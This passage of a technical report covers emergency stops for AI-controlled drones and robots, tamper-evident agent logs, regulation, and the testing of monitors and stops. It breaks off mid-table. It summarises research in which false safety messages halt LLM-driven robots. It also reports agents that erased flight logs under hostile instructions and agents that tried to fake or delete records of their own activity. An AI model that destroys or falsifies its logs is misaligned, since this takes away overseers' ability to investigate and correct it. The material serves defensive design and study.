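Making an emergency stop available to everyone does not guarantee that somebody will use it. On 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

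Perez argues that the rules for a stop must cover who has authority to use it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. In the example of the farm worker in the north field, a remote operator might see only normal telemetry while somebody at the edge of the field sees the drone descending towards a person. That observer should be able to stop the descent without first convincing the operator.

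The milder the stop, the more people can safely have access to it. Anyone near a slow ground robot should be able to reach a stop button on it. For a drone, the whole field crew could have a hold button, while only the safety pilot, who is watching the aircraft and knows what is below it, can cut the motors. The crew also needs to know in advance that nobody will punish them for a stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

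### Robots halted by false safety messages

Unnecessary stops can cause accidents, and an attacker can also use them to prevent a robot from doing its job.

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether false safety messages could halt a simulated household robot. The tests covered four models, seven sets of instructions for handling such messages, three deployment arrangements and 40 generated scenes. In the worst case, 98.3% of the attacks succeeded.

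Every set of instructions that reduced the attacks' success also made the robot less responsive to real hazards. Some models stopped less often but sent false alerts or waited for further instructions instead, so the work still went undone. Removing one model's safety training changed the attacks' success rate by only 0.7 percentage points, so that training does not seem to be the main reason they work.

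The highest figure comes from conditions unusually favourable to the attacker. Averaged over all the messages and instructions, single false messages succeeded in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the operator's commands had their own trusted channel, and in 4.9% to 14.0% with the other arrangements. Even without a false message, one model chose an action that did not advance the task in 9.8% to 59.8% of trials, depending on its instructions. The study tested only the models' decisions, not the movements of a real robot.

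Steinberg and Gal conclude that the solution is to change the system's architecture rather than improve the prompts. A verified stop signal should go directly to the vehicle's controller, so that it works regardless of the model's output. The system can respond to an unverified warning by slowing down and checking its sensors. Some false alarms will still interrupt the robot, but pausing for a few seconds and then continuing takes much less time than waiting for a person to restart it.

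### When many vehicles stop at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street, including at junctions, and added to the congestion. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that the replies were delayed. A single waiting car is usually only a nuisance, but dozens can block the streets that emergency vehicles need.

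Designers can estimate this problem. If each request takes 20 seconds and 30 people are answering, they can handle 90 requests a minute. If 300 requests arrive at once, the last car waits more than three minutes. Letting cars pull over while they wait, if they can do so safely, would help more than adding a few staff.

A fleet of drones has a similar problem. If an operator orders ten drones to return to the same landing pad, they may collide on the way. Sending them at different heights and landing them one at a time avoids this, but if each landing takes 40 seconds, the tenth drone needs enough charge to wait six minutes. Several landing sites would be better. Perez draws the same lesson from railways, where stopping one train affects the others, and from chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

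### Stopping a model service

Governments and companies can also withdraw a model from use, which is different from stopping a vehicle. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and finished doing so on 1 July.

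Withdrawing the model halts only the agent, so a drone keeps flying. The host application should therefore treat an unavailable model as a fault, command the autopilot to hold position or return, and alert the operator. It should not switch to a different model in flight unless someone has already tested that model with the vehicle.

Withdrawing a model also affects the many people who use it for unrelated tasks, such as answering questions and writing software. In an emergency involving one aircraft, the operator's own stop is faster and affects nobody else. Withdrawal makes more sense when a fault in the model could affect many operators, who would need time to land their vehicles before the model is withdrawn.

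### What the law requires

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when operation may resume.

Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nothing had stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where the harm was physical, this was usually because the technical means to stop the system were missing. Two language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are approximate. A database of harmful incidents also leaves out most cases in which a stop worked in time.

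The best-known requirement is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For a drone in flight, that wording fits landing much better than cutting the motors, but the Act does not define a safe state for each kind of machine. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

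Article 14 of the AI Act mostly applies to cars and drones indirectly. The Act leaves AI safety components in motor vehicles and unmanned aircraft to vehicle and aviation law, so manufacturers have to look there for stopping requirements. The European Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules under those laws. Many small ground robots instead come under machinery law, which already requires most machines to have an emergency stop.

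Members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. By early October, according to Perez, Congress had not created any federal system for stopping AI. An executive order from June recognises the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may order a halt.

The European Union requires a separate flight-termination device on untethered drones in its C5 and C6 classes, which operators can use for certain higher-risk flights. The device must force the drone down, prevent it from flying sideways under power, and work independently of the automatic flight controls. A radio switch that relies on the autopilot to disarm the motors, like the one in the DroneServer tests, would probably not qualify. The main US rules for small commercial drones, Part 107, do not require such a device, but pilots must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if they lose control of it.

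## Keeping logs that reveal tampering

After a crash or an emergency stop, an investigator has to work out what happened, often from a log kept by the company that may be at fault. The log needs enough detail to reconstruct the agent's decision, and any later changes to the log need to be detectable.

### What to record

Suppose that drone B descended towards the worker in the north field and a crew member pressed the hold button. The investigator would need these records:

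| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The operator's order, word for word | Did the operator require the field to be empty? |
| Versions of the model, its prompt and its settings | Can the investigator run the same system again? |
| Inputs, including images and documents | What information did the model have? |
| The reasoning trace, if the provider supplies one | What reason did the model give? |
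| Tool calls, with the gate's verdicts | What did the model request, and which rules did the gate apply? |
| Messages between agents | Where did the claim that the field was clear come from? |
| Telemetry | Where were the drones, and where did their cameras point? |
| Monitor alarms | Did any monitor detect that half the field was unsearched? |
| Stop commands | How long after the button press did the descent end? |

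Versions are easy to leave out of a log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model, prompt templates and settings were active at the time and who approved them, but these details are often scattered across configuration files and email threads. A drone operator also has to track versions of the gate's rules, the geofence and the autopilot firmware.

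*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a record with eight parts for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which inputs the model used, which software versions were loaded, and which other agent requested the action. It leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it can contain private information, and the provider's contract may forbid storing it. For a vehicle, the reasoning is worth keeping where the contract allows, since it may be the only sign that the agent was surveying the wrong field.

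The log should contain both the call the model requested and the command that left the gate, because some gates change a call instead of refusing it. In Homaei and colleagues' simulated swarm, each record contains the schedule the model proposed, the schedule the drones carried out and the result of every check in between.

### A sample record

This is how drone B's descent might appear, with invented values:

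```
sequence:         412
time:             10:02:16.204 UTC, error at most 0.02 s
order:            operator order 3
model:            version 5.2, prompt version 14
inputs:           digest 8c1f..., includes drone A's message
reasoning:        digest 51d0...
requested:        descend to 10 m
gate:             allowed, rule set 7
sent:             descend to 10 m
previous digest:  e7a2...
```

The digest is a short fingerprint of the full inputs and reasoning, which the operator stores separately. The autopilot's reply goes into a later record because adding it to this one would change a completed record.

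Every device needs to keep the same time. If a drone's clock is three seconds fast, its report could appear to have arrived before the drone sent it. Satellite navigation receivers provide accurate time, and the log should note the likely clock error in case a receiver loses its signal. Sequence numbers also show the order of one device's records, even if its clock is wrong.

Separate fields make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a search of the relevant field returned only the correct one. They designed both the failure and the searches, and a good commercial search tool would probably do better than their plain-text baseline.

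### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length digest. The same data always produce the same digest, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

A hash chain includes each digest in the calculation of the next:

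**hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)**

H is the hash function, *hᵢ* is the digest of record *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each digest therefore depends on every record before it.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It joins the previous digest to the new record, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose that a log contains three height readings, 20, 60 and 15 metres, and somebody changes the second to 30 to hide an illegal climb. The chain starts from 00:

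| Record | Original calculation | Calculation after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0020 → 20 | 0020 → 20 |
| 2 | 2060 → 23 | 2030 → 90 |
| 3 | 2315 → 84 | 9015 → 91 |

An inspector who recalculates the chain gets 90 for the second record, but the log contains 23, so verification fails. If the culprit also replaces the 23 with 90, verification fails at the third record, where the inspector gets 91 and the log contains 84.

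But the culprit can also replace the 84 with 91. All three records then pass, and nothing in the log shows that the drone ever climbed to 60 metres. Real hash functions do not prevent this. They are public and fast, so anyone who controls the machine can rebuild the chain in seconds. Only a copy of the original final digest, 84, kept somewhere else would reveal the change.

The recording software also has to write the same record the same way every time. If one program writes a height as "20" and another as "20.0", the digests differ and an unaltered log fails verification. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a standard binary format that fixes the order of the fields and the form of the numbers. Joined fields also need clear boundaries. Otherwise "1" followed by "23" and "12" followed by "3" both become "123", and two different records share a digest.

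### Keys that change after every record

In 1999 the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a way to protect old records from an intruder who later takes over the machine. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a hash chain combined with evolving keys.

The recorder starts with a secret key and gives a copy to a trusted party. For each record, it uses the current key to calculate an authentication code, a kind of digest that only somebody with that key can produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one:

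**Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)**

An intruder who breaks in at record 500 finds key 500 and can calculate key 501 from it. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot calculate key 499 or forge a code for any earlier record. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. The trusted party can recalculate every key from the first one and check the whole log.

From record 500 onwards, the intruder has valid keys and can write anything. They can also delete the most recent records, so the inspector needs to know how many there should be. The method works well against outsiders who break in late, but it offers no protection against an operator who secretly kept the first key. Investigators who suspect the operator therefore need a stronger method.

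### Merkle trees

To prove that one record belongs to a long chain, the operator may have to hand over every record up to the next trusted digest, including many unrelated to the incident.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing records in pairs. With four records whose digests are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the top of the tree, called the root, is:

**root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))**

To prove that the third record is in the tree, the operator gives the investigator that record, *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*), without disclosing the other three records. The investigator calculates *c* from the record, computes H(*c* ‖ *d*), combines it with H(*a* ‖ *b*) and compares the result with the trusted root.

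Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied such trees to tamper-evident logs. As Xing and colleagues explain, the proof length then grows with the logarithm of the number of records. The main DroneServer trials produced 80,551 logged calls. In a tree of that size, each proof needs 17 digests, or 544 bytes with SHA-256.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. Their recorder chains the individual records, builds a Merkle tree for every hundred records, and chains the roots of those trees. Deleting a whole batch therefore breaks the link between the batches on either side.

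### Signatures and anchors

A digital signature on the latest digest shows that somebody with the signing key approved it. But if the key is on the same computer as the log, an intruder can rebuild the chain and sign it again. A separate security chip can stop the intruder from copying the key, although the intruder may still be able to use the compromised computer to get signatures from the chip. An operator who owns the key can always sign a new version of the log.

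An anchor removes this dependence on the operator by giving another party a copy of the digest, which anyone can then compare with the log. In the toy example, if the drone had sent the digest 84 to its insurer before the change, the rebuilt chain ending in 91 would not match.

The interval between anchors determines how much of the record an attacker can rewrite without detection. With one anchor a minute, somebody who takes over the machine just before the next anchor can rewrite up to a minute of records. At ten telemetry readings a second, that is up to 600 readings, and a drone flying at 5 metres a second covers 300 metres in that minute.

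A crash can also destroy any records not yet copied off the vehicle. An anchor does not prevent this loss, because nobody can recover a record from its digest. If the drone sends its records to the ground once a minute, up to a minute of them can disappear, and investigators most need the final minute before a crash. It is better to send each record as soon as it exists and to anchor immediately after an alarm, a stop command or a refused call.

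A poor link leaves more time to edit the log undetected, since the drone cannot send an anchor until the connection returns. An operator could also delay an anchor deliberately to gain that time. If anchors are due every minute, the recipient should raise an alarm when one is late.

### Where to anchor

There are four common choices:

| Anchor | How it works | What the investigator has to trust |
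|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | The operator signs the latest digest and sends it to another party, such as an insurer | The recipient, and the security of the signing key |
| Timestamp service | An outside authority adds the time and signs the result | The authority |
| Transparency log | An organisation adds the digest to a public Merkle tree that others can monitor | The organisation, and that somebody is monitoring it |
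| Blockchain | Many computers agree on a shared public record that includes the digest | That the network stays available and does not reverse the entry |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only the blockchain option and compared the others by argument. They conclude a blockchain is useful mainly when the parties to a dispute did not agree beforehand on whom to trust. A transparency log or a timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for companies that have already agreed on an auditor. Most drone operators are probably in this position, since they can choose an insurer, customer or timestamp service before the first flight.

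Cost is not a strong argument against blockchains, at least on cheaper networks. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation needed for 100 anchors on a test network, then estimated the price of anchoring 100,000 records. At one record a second, that is about 28 hours of operation:

| Records per anchor | Time between anchors | Cheaper secondary network | Main Ethereum network |
|---|---|---|---|
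| 10 | 10 s | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 s | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 min | $0.23 | $689 |

These prices depend on fees and exchange rates, which change often. Anchoring the records of a 20-minute flight on the cheaper network would cost about 3 cents at 100 records per anchor.

An anchor shows that a digest existed by a certain time, but not exactly when the event happened. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that network delays can cause anchors from several agents to arrive in a different order from the events they describe. Drone B may have acted after drone A even if drone B's anchor arrived first. To establish the order of events, the investigator needs sequence numbers and links from each message to the one it answers.

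### Agent Flight Recorder's results

Bindschaedler and colleagues added one layer of protection at a time and altered a log of 10,000 synthetic records at ten positions. This table shows how often each version detected the change:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
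| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the last record because each record in this design contains only the digest of the one before it, so no later record held the last record's digest. The Merkle tree caught these changes because the recorder had already stored a digest of the last record when it completed the batch.

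Only anchors detected the fourth kind of tampering, in which an operator shows a regulator one log and an insurer another, each with a valid chain. The regulator and insurer would not notice unless they compared the two logs or checked both against the same anchor.

These percentages show that the software does its calculations correctly, but they do not measure resistance to a capable intruder. The simulated attacker who edited or deleted records evidently did not rebuild the digests that followed, since a rebuilt chain would have passed the hash-chain check every time. An attacker with full control of the machine could rebuild the unanchored Merkle trees as well.

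The full version took a median of 48 microseconds per record, compared with 20 for plain logging, and increased each record from 272 to 512 bytes. One record in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare an anchor, which it could do in the background. DroneServer already spends about a millisecond saving each log entry, so hashing would hardly slow it down. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran these tests on an Apple computer, mostly with synthetic data, and a drone's small onboard computer would probably be slower.

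### AuthGuard-R's record

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, describe a gate that compares each action a robot's language model proposes with a mission that the operator has signed. For every decision, the gate calculates:

**Lᵢ = H(Lᵢ₋₁ ‖ mission ‖ i ‖ aᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ eᵢ)**

Each record in this hash chain contains the mission's identifier, the record number *i*, the action *a*, the robot's state *s*, the time *t*, the decision *d* and a digest of the evidence *e*. The evidence includes the mission version, the gate's reason for its decision, the verdict of a separate safety check and the source of each relevant value.

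Logging the source of each value in a command is especially useful to an investigator. Suppose a delivery robot tries to go to Room 103 although the operator signed an order for Room 101. If the log shows that "103" came from text in a camera image, the investigator knows that the robot read it on a sign and that no operator changed the order.

Chepuri and Srivastava recognise that somebody could delete the whole log or replace it with a new chain. The gate therefore regularly anchors the log by signing the latest digest or sending it to a separate service. They suggest anchoring after every privileged action when the risk is high, and at the end of each mission for a low-risk simulation. They also prove that nobody can change an anchored record undetected without breaking the hash function. The proof assumes that the gate wrote the record correctly.

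### Keep a copy where the agent cannot reach it

DroneServer's append-only audit log has no signatures, so anybody with sufficient access to the computer can still edit the file by other means.

One of DroneServer's tools erases the flight logs on the aircraft. Ramos Silva and Burke report that in individual simulated trials with hostile instructions, models completed the required confirmation and erased them. The server kept a separate log, which still contained the command. If that log had been on the aircraft and the same tool could have erased it, the models could have removed the evidence of what they had done.

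Agents have also interfered with records outside these trials. Brömme recounts that investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found that agents had tried to fake, edit or delete transcripts of their own activity. A few demonstrations of faked tool calls succeeded.

An agent should have no tool for deleting logs. It can keep its own copy of the log to track the mission, but the copy for investigators should be on a separate computer that accepts new records and offers no way to change old ones. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an authorisation gateway built on this principle. The gateway runs on a different machine from the agent, and the agent has no credentials for it. Even so, someone with full access to the database could rewrite the entire chain, and only an outside anchor would reveal the change.

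### What an intact log does not prove

If a log matches its anchor, nobody has changed it since the anchor was recorded, but its records may have been false when they were written. The drone with the overheated barometer would have logged the wrong height, and a hash chain would have preserved that height. A false report of success can also have a valid digest.

Events may also be missing from the log. If an agent sends a command through a radio link that bypasses the gate, the gate cannot record it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder cannot reveal an event left out of a batch before the recorder completed that batch. They suggest running the gate on hardware that can prove which software it has loaded. This would make it harder for an operator to disable recording unnoticed.

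A second record from an independent source is a more practical check. If the gate's log contains 14 commands and the autopilot's log contains 15, one command reached the drone without passing through the gate. The comparison works only if no single fault or person could have removed the command from both logs.

Even if a reasoning trace is intact, the model may have acted for a different reason from the one it wrote down. Hashing the trace proves only that the text hasn't changed since the recorder received it.

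### Storage, privacy and deletion

Digests take up little storage. A driving VLA that produces ten trajectories a second, with a 512-byte record for each, would need about 18 megabytes an hour. Xing and colleagues calculate that the security data added 0.9% to the size of a conversation record containing 21 kilobytes of text.

Images take far more space than text. One camera recording at 5 megabits a second produces over 2 gigabytes an hour. An operator can hash the video in short segments, put the digests in the log and store the video elsewhere. The log can also store repeated text once and then refer to its digest until the text changes. For example, DroneServer's tool descriptions go to the model on every turn and come to roughly 90 kilobytes if a token averages four characters.

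The record of a flight may show people's faces, gardens and number plates. Keeping such material out of the chain and encrypting it separately protects privacy without weakening the proof. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each record its own encryption key:

**batch key = F(master secret, batch number)**

**record key = F(batch key, record number)**

F produces a key that reveals nothing about the key or secret it came from. An investigator who needs three records out of a thousand can receive the keys to those three but cannot work out the others. However, if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read every record in that batch.

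Privacy law may require an operator to delete somebody's image, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can change. The usual solution is to destroy the image's encryption key, which makes the image unreadable but leaves its digest in place, so the chain can still be verified. Kodathala's gateway similarly clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row and its digest.

In the scheme above, destroying only the record key does not make a record unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the record key again. The operator has to destroy the batch key, which makes all hundred records unreadable unless the operator first re-encrypts the other 99 under a new key.

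Even a digest can reveal private information if the original is easy to guess. For example, somebody could hash every possible number plate until one matched. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator deletes that number together with the image. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does depends on the country and on what the remaining data reveal.

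Deletion should also leave a trace. Xing and colleagues designed a system for chatbot conversations that replaces a deleted conversation's digest with one that marks the deletion and still commits to what was there before. A drone log could do the same and also record who ordered the deletion and why. After an accident, the operator should suspend all routine deletion until the investigation ends.

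### What the law requires operators to record

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can stay in lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Each car needs a recorder that stores an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. Each entry includes a reason and a time accurate to within one second. A vision-language-action model driving a car can produce ten trajectories a second, so these entries alone could not show which trajectory caused a crash.

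The UN has since drawn up broader rules for automated driving systems, which reached the adoption stage in 2026. These rules also provide for data storage and require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety problems. They bind manufacturers only in countries that apply them.

China's standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a data recorder in vehicles with automated driving functions. The recorder must store events such as activation and takeover requests, and measurements from around the time of a collision.

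The United States relies more on reporting. A National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order, as amended in June 2025, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within five days. The order does not specify how a vehicle should record the model's decisions.

Recording and reporting rules are lighter for small drones. In the European Union, operators in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk flights, must keep information about their operations for three years. Under the main US rules, a pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Neither set of rules requires an ordinary small drone to carry a crash-resistant recorder.

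Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The start of these requirements has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as AI safety components in road traffic management, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Like Article 14, Article 12 applies to most cars and drones only indirectly.

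Regulation 157 requires adequate protection against manipulation, including erasure, and the Chinese standard also requires manufacturers to protect stored data. But neither specifies a hash chain or an outside anchor, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence. A manufacturer could comply with a sealed recorder that only its own engineers can read, which would be little help to someone in a dispute with the manufacturer.

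None of the rules expressly requires a record of a model's written reasoning. Article 12 is broad enough that a provider might log it, but the recorders in cars mainly store events and measurements. An operator who wants to keep the reasoning has to arrange this with the model's provider before an accident, because the provider may have deleted it by the time an investigator asks.

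## Testing the monitors, stops and logs together

When Ramos Silva and Burke killed the client program during a simulated survey, the aircraft flew on as intended, but the program recording its telemetry stopped when the client did. They reconstructed the rest of the flight from the server's log and checked it against the autopilot's log. A safeguard can pass every one of its own tests and still fail because something happens to another part of the system, so the operator also has to test the monitors, stops and logs together.

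### The procedure

Testing proceeds in steps, starting with the cheapest and safest tests. The operator should write down the limits for each step before the first test, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

| Step | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inject faults in simulation | Which alarm each fault raises, and how quickly | A missing or late alarm, or the wrong response |
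| 2. Repeat on restrained hardware | The same, and how far the delays differ from simulation | A delay longer than the safety margin allows |
| 3. Break each link and sensor | What the vehicle does during the loss and after it ends | A monitor reports "normal" without data, or the vehicle starts moving without an order |
| 4. Trigger every stop during motion | Time and distance from the button press to a safe state | Any single stop that exceeds the limit |
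| 5. Alter the log | Which copies the inspector rejects | An altered copy passes, or an untouched copy fails |
| 6. Repeat after each change | Differences from the last full run | A test that used to pass now fails, or nobody repeated it |

### A battery alarm that could not go off

DroneServer's rules for returning home at 25% charge and landing at 10% could not take effect on ArduPilot. The code compared the battery reading with 0.25 and 0.10 because a software library's documentation described the charge as a fraction, but the library returned a percentage. Even a battery at 5% would have read 5.0, so the drone would have run out of power without triggering either rule.

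A monitor with this fault looks the same as a working one on any flight that ends with plenty of charge. Ramos Silva and Burke found the fault when they added pre-mission battery checks. They now convert the reading, and an automated test checks that both conventions give the same result.

An ordinary software test could easily have missed it. A programmer who trusted the documentation would feed the rule a made-up reading of 0.20, see the drone turn back and record a pass. To catch the error, the test has to drain a real or simulated battery and read its level through the same library the drone uses in flight.

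According to PX4's simulation guide, its simulated battery stops draining at 50% by default so that low-battery reactions do not interrupt other tests. A tester therefore has to lower that minimum, using the parameter SIM_BAT_MIN_PCT, to 25% or less to test the return rule and to 10% or less to test the landing rule as well.

DroneServer also had a battery fault with the opposite effect. When a battery was uncalibrated, the software could report a made-up charge of 10%, which contributed to some models' refusals to fly. The test should therefore check that the alarm stays silent when the battery is full, and that the software reports "unknown" when it has no valid reading.

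### Injecting faults in simulation

PX4's *System Failure Injection* describes a built-in way to make sensors and other parts fail on command. A sensor can stop reporting, repeat the same value, send random noise, send a wrong but plausible value, or report slowly, late or intermittently.

Silent sensors and stuck sensors test different monitors. A check for missing telemetry detects a height sensor that stops reporting, but not one that keeps sending "20 metres" while the drone sinks. To detect the stuck sensor, the monitor must compare the height readings with a second source, such as the vertical speed.

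The tester must confirm that each fault really occurred, for example by looking at the raw sensor data. If the command to break a sensor has no effect, the drone flies normally and the test appears to pass. PX4 leaves fault injection off by default, and according to its version 1.14 documentation, many failure types are not broadly implemented. Some of the autopilot's safety routines are also off by default in simulation, according to PX4's *Simulate Failsafes*, so the tester has to switch them on first.

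Zheng and colleagues recommend testing close to safety boundaries, where behaviour changes from normal to unsafe. For the battery rule, that means testing at readings of 26%, 25% and 24%, and for a geofence, at points 2 metres inside and outside. These tests also help engineers choose a monitor's threshold, although Zheng and colleagues caution that the tests provide evidence for a threshold, not a formal guarantee.

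### Moving to restrained hardware

The first hardware tests can connect the real flight controller, with its normal settings, to a simulated aircraft. This can reveal a safety routine that works only with the simulator's settings. The next tests use the real vehicle with its propellers removed or its wheels off the ground, followed by slow movement in a cage or on a closed track.

For their caged flights, Ramos Silva and Burke set a ceiling of 3 metres and a speed limit of 2 metres a second, and placed the geofence just inside the net. The flights revealed a delay that had not appeared in simulation, where hover times on the two autopilots were almost identical. Reading the position took about 0.13 seconds on the ArduPilot drone but 1.13 seconds on the PX4 drone, so the same model could check its position about once a second on the ArduPilot drone and once every 2.2 seconds on the PX4 drone.

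Tests in a cage can also miss problems that appear only at higher speeds or longer distances. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a drone flying at 10 metres a second needs 25 times as far to brake as it does at 2. A short-range radio test does not show how the radio will perform a kilometre away behind a building. The operator has to test braking and radio performance separately over empty ground, raising the speed and distance in small steps.

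### Breaking links and sensors

The tester should cut each connection in turn, including the radio, satellite positioning, and the connections to the model provider, host application and tool server. In simulation, the tester can make some of these cuts by changing one setting. For example, ArduPilot's *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* describes SIM_RC_FAIL, which simulates a complete loss of the pilot's radio.

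Testing what happens when the connection is restored is just as important. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* explains that an aircraft's response to a long radio loss can continue after the signal returns, until the pilot changes the flight mode. But if the pilot moved the mode switch during the loss, the aircraft enters the new mode when the signal returns. A worried pilot may well try every switch while the aircraft is not responding, so the test should include moving the mode switch during the loss.

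The tester should then combine faults, because one fault can change how the vehicle responds to another. For example, if the battery runs low while an aircraft is already responding to a lost radio link, the low-battery routine may change the flight mode again.

This step would expose a known defect in DroneServer, which subscribes only once to the autopilot's updates on whether the drone is airborne. If those updates stop, the tool that reports the drone's status stops responding, even if the link has recovered.

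### Stopping a moving vehicle

The tester should trigger each stop while the vehicle is climbing, turning, travelling at full speed and landing, and while the model is partway through a reply. In some runs, the tester should first kill the host application or disconnect the network, since the stop has to work without them. Motor cuts should be tested at a low height with a net in place.

The measurement starts when the person presses the button and ends when the vehicle is in a safe state. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, argues that an average response time should never hide occasional delays that exceed a safety deadline. If 49 stops take 0.8 seconds each and one takes 4 seconds, the average is under 0.9 seconds. But a drone flying at 5 metres a second travels 20 metres before the slow stop takes effect, compared with 4 metres for the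 others.

The total also includes the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide to act. The tester can measure that time by introducing a fault without telling the operator when.

### Altering the log

To check that the logs reveal tampering, a tester makes several copies of a flight log and alters some of them. The altered copies should include one with an edited record, one with a deleted record, one with a missing ending, and one whose digests the tester has recomputed after an edit. An inspector who does not know which copies are genuine then checks them all against the anchors. The copy with recomputed digests matters most, because a hash chain alone would not reveal the edit.

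The log also has to be complete. Ramos Silva and Burke reread their raw files and found that a supplementary recording system had been defective in at least 44% of their trials. None of their verdicts depended on that system.

The tester can check for gaps in the log by comparing it with a separate recording of the same flight. The tester can also cut the recorder's power during a flight to measure how many seconds of data a crash would destroy.

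### Repeating the tests

DroneServer's developers run 937 small software tests whenever anyone submits a change. Another 116 tests use a simulated autopilot and run every night and after each change to the main version of the code. These tests use ArduPilot 4.5.7, but the main ArduPilot trials used a development build of 4.7.0, so a pass on one version is only indirect evidence about the other.

The *Eurasia Review* article also calls for reassessment when an agent gets a new model, tool or permission, or when the way it delegates work changes. Operators could sensibly run the automated tests after every change, and the full procedure, including hardware, after a change of model, firmware or stopping equipment. A model provider can also change or withdraw a model without the operator's agreement. In the DroneServer trials, a preview model replaced one that its provider had withdrawn during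 the study.

### What a clean result proves

No drone left the permitted zone in DroneServer's 110 geofence trials, but this does not show that the true escape rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without an escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3 divided by *n*.

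| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 62 | 4.7% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 110 trials therefore give an upper bound of about 2.7% on the escape rate of the model and gate together. The model refused the order in 48 trials, so only 62 tested the gate, and the upper bound for the gate alone is about 4.7%.

Both figures assume that the trials were independent and representative of real use. The 110 trials consisted of five repeats for each of 22 combinations of model and autopilot. If the five repeats always had the same outcome, the 110 trials would provide only as much evidence as 22, and the bound would rise to about 13%. The trials were not representative, because every one used a destination 50 kilometres away.

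A test that gets no reply can also be ambiguous. Ramos Silva and Burke scanned their five computers from the public internet to check that nobody outside could send commands. All 65,535 ports that use TCP, a protocol that normally answers a connection request, blocked the scan. They also got no reply from the ports they tried with UDP, which many drone links use, but they acknowledge that a UDP service can receive a message without answering. A better test would send a harmless command from outside and check at the drone's end whether it arrived.

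### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose that one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 90% of dangerous decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones. In a million decisions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
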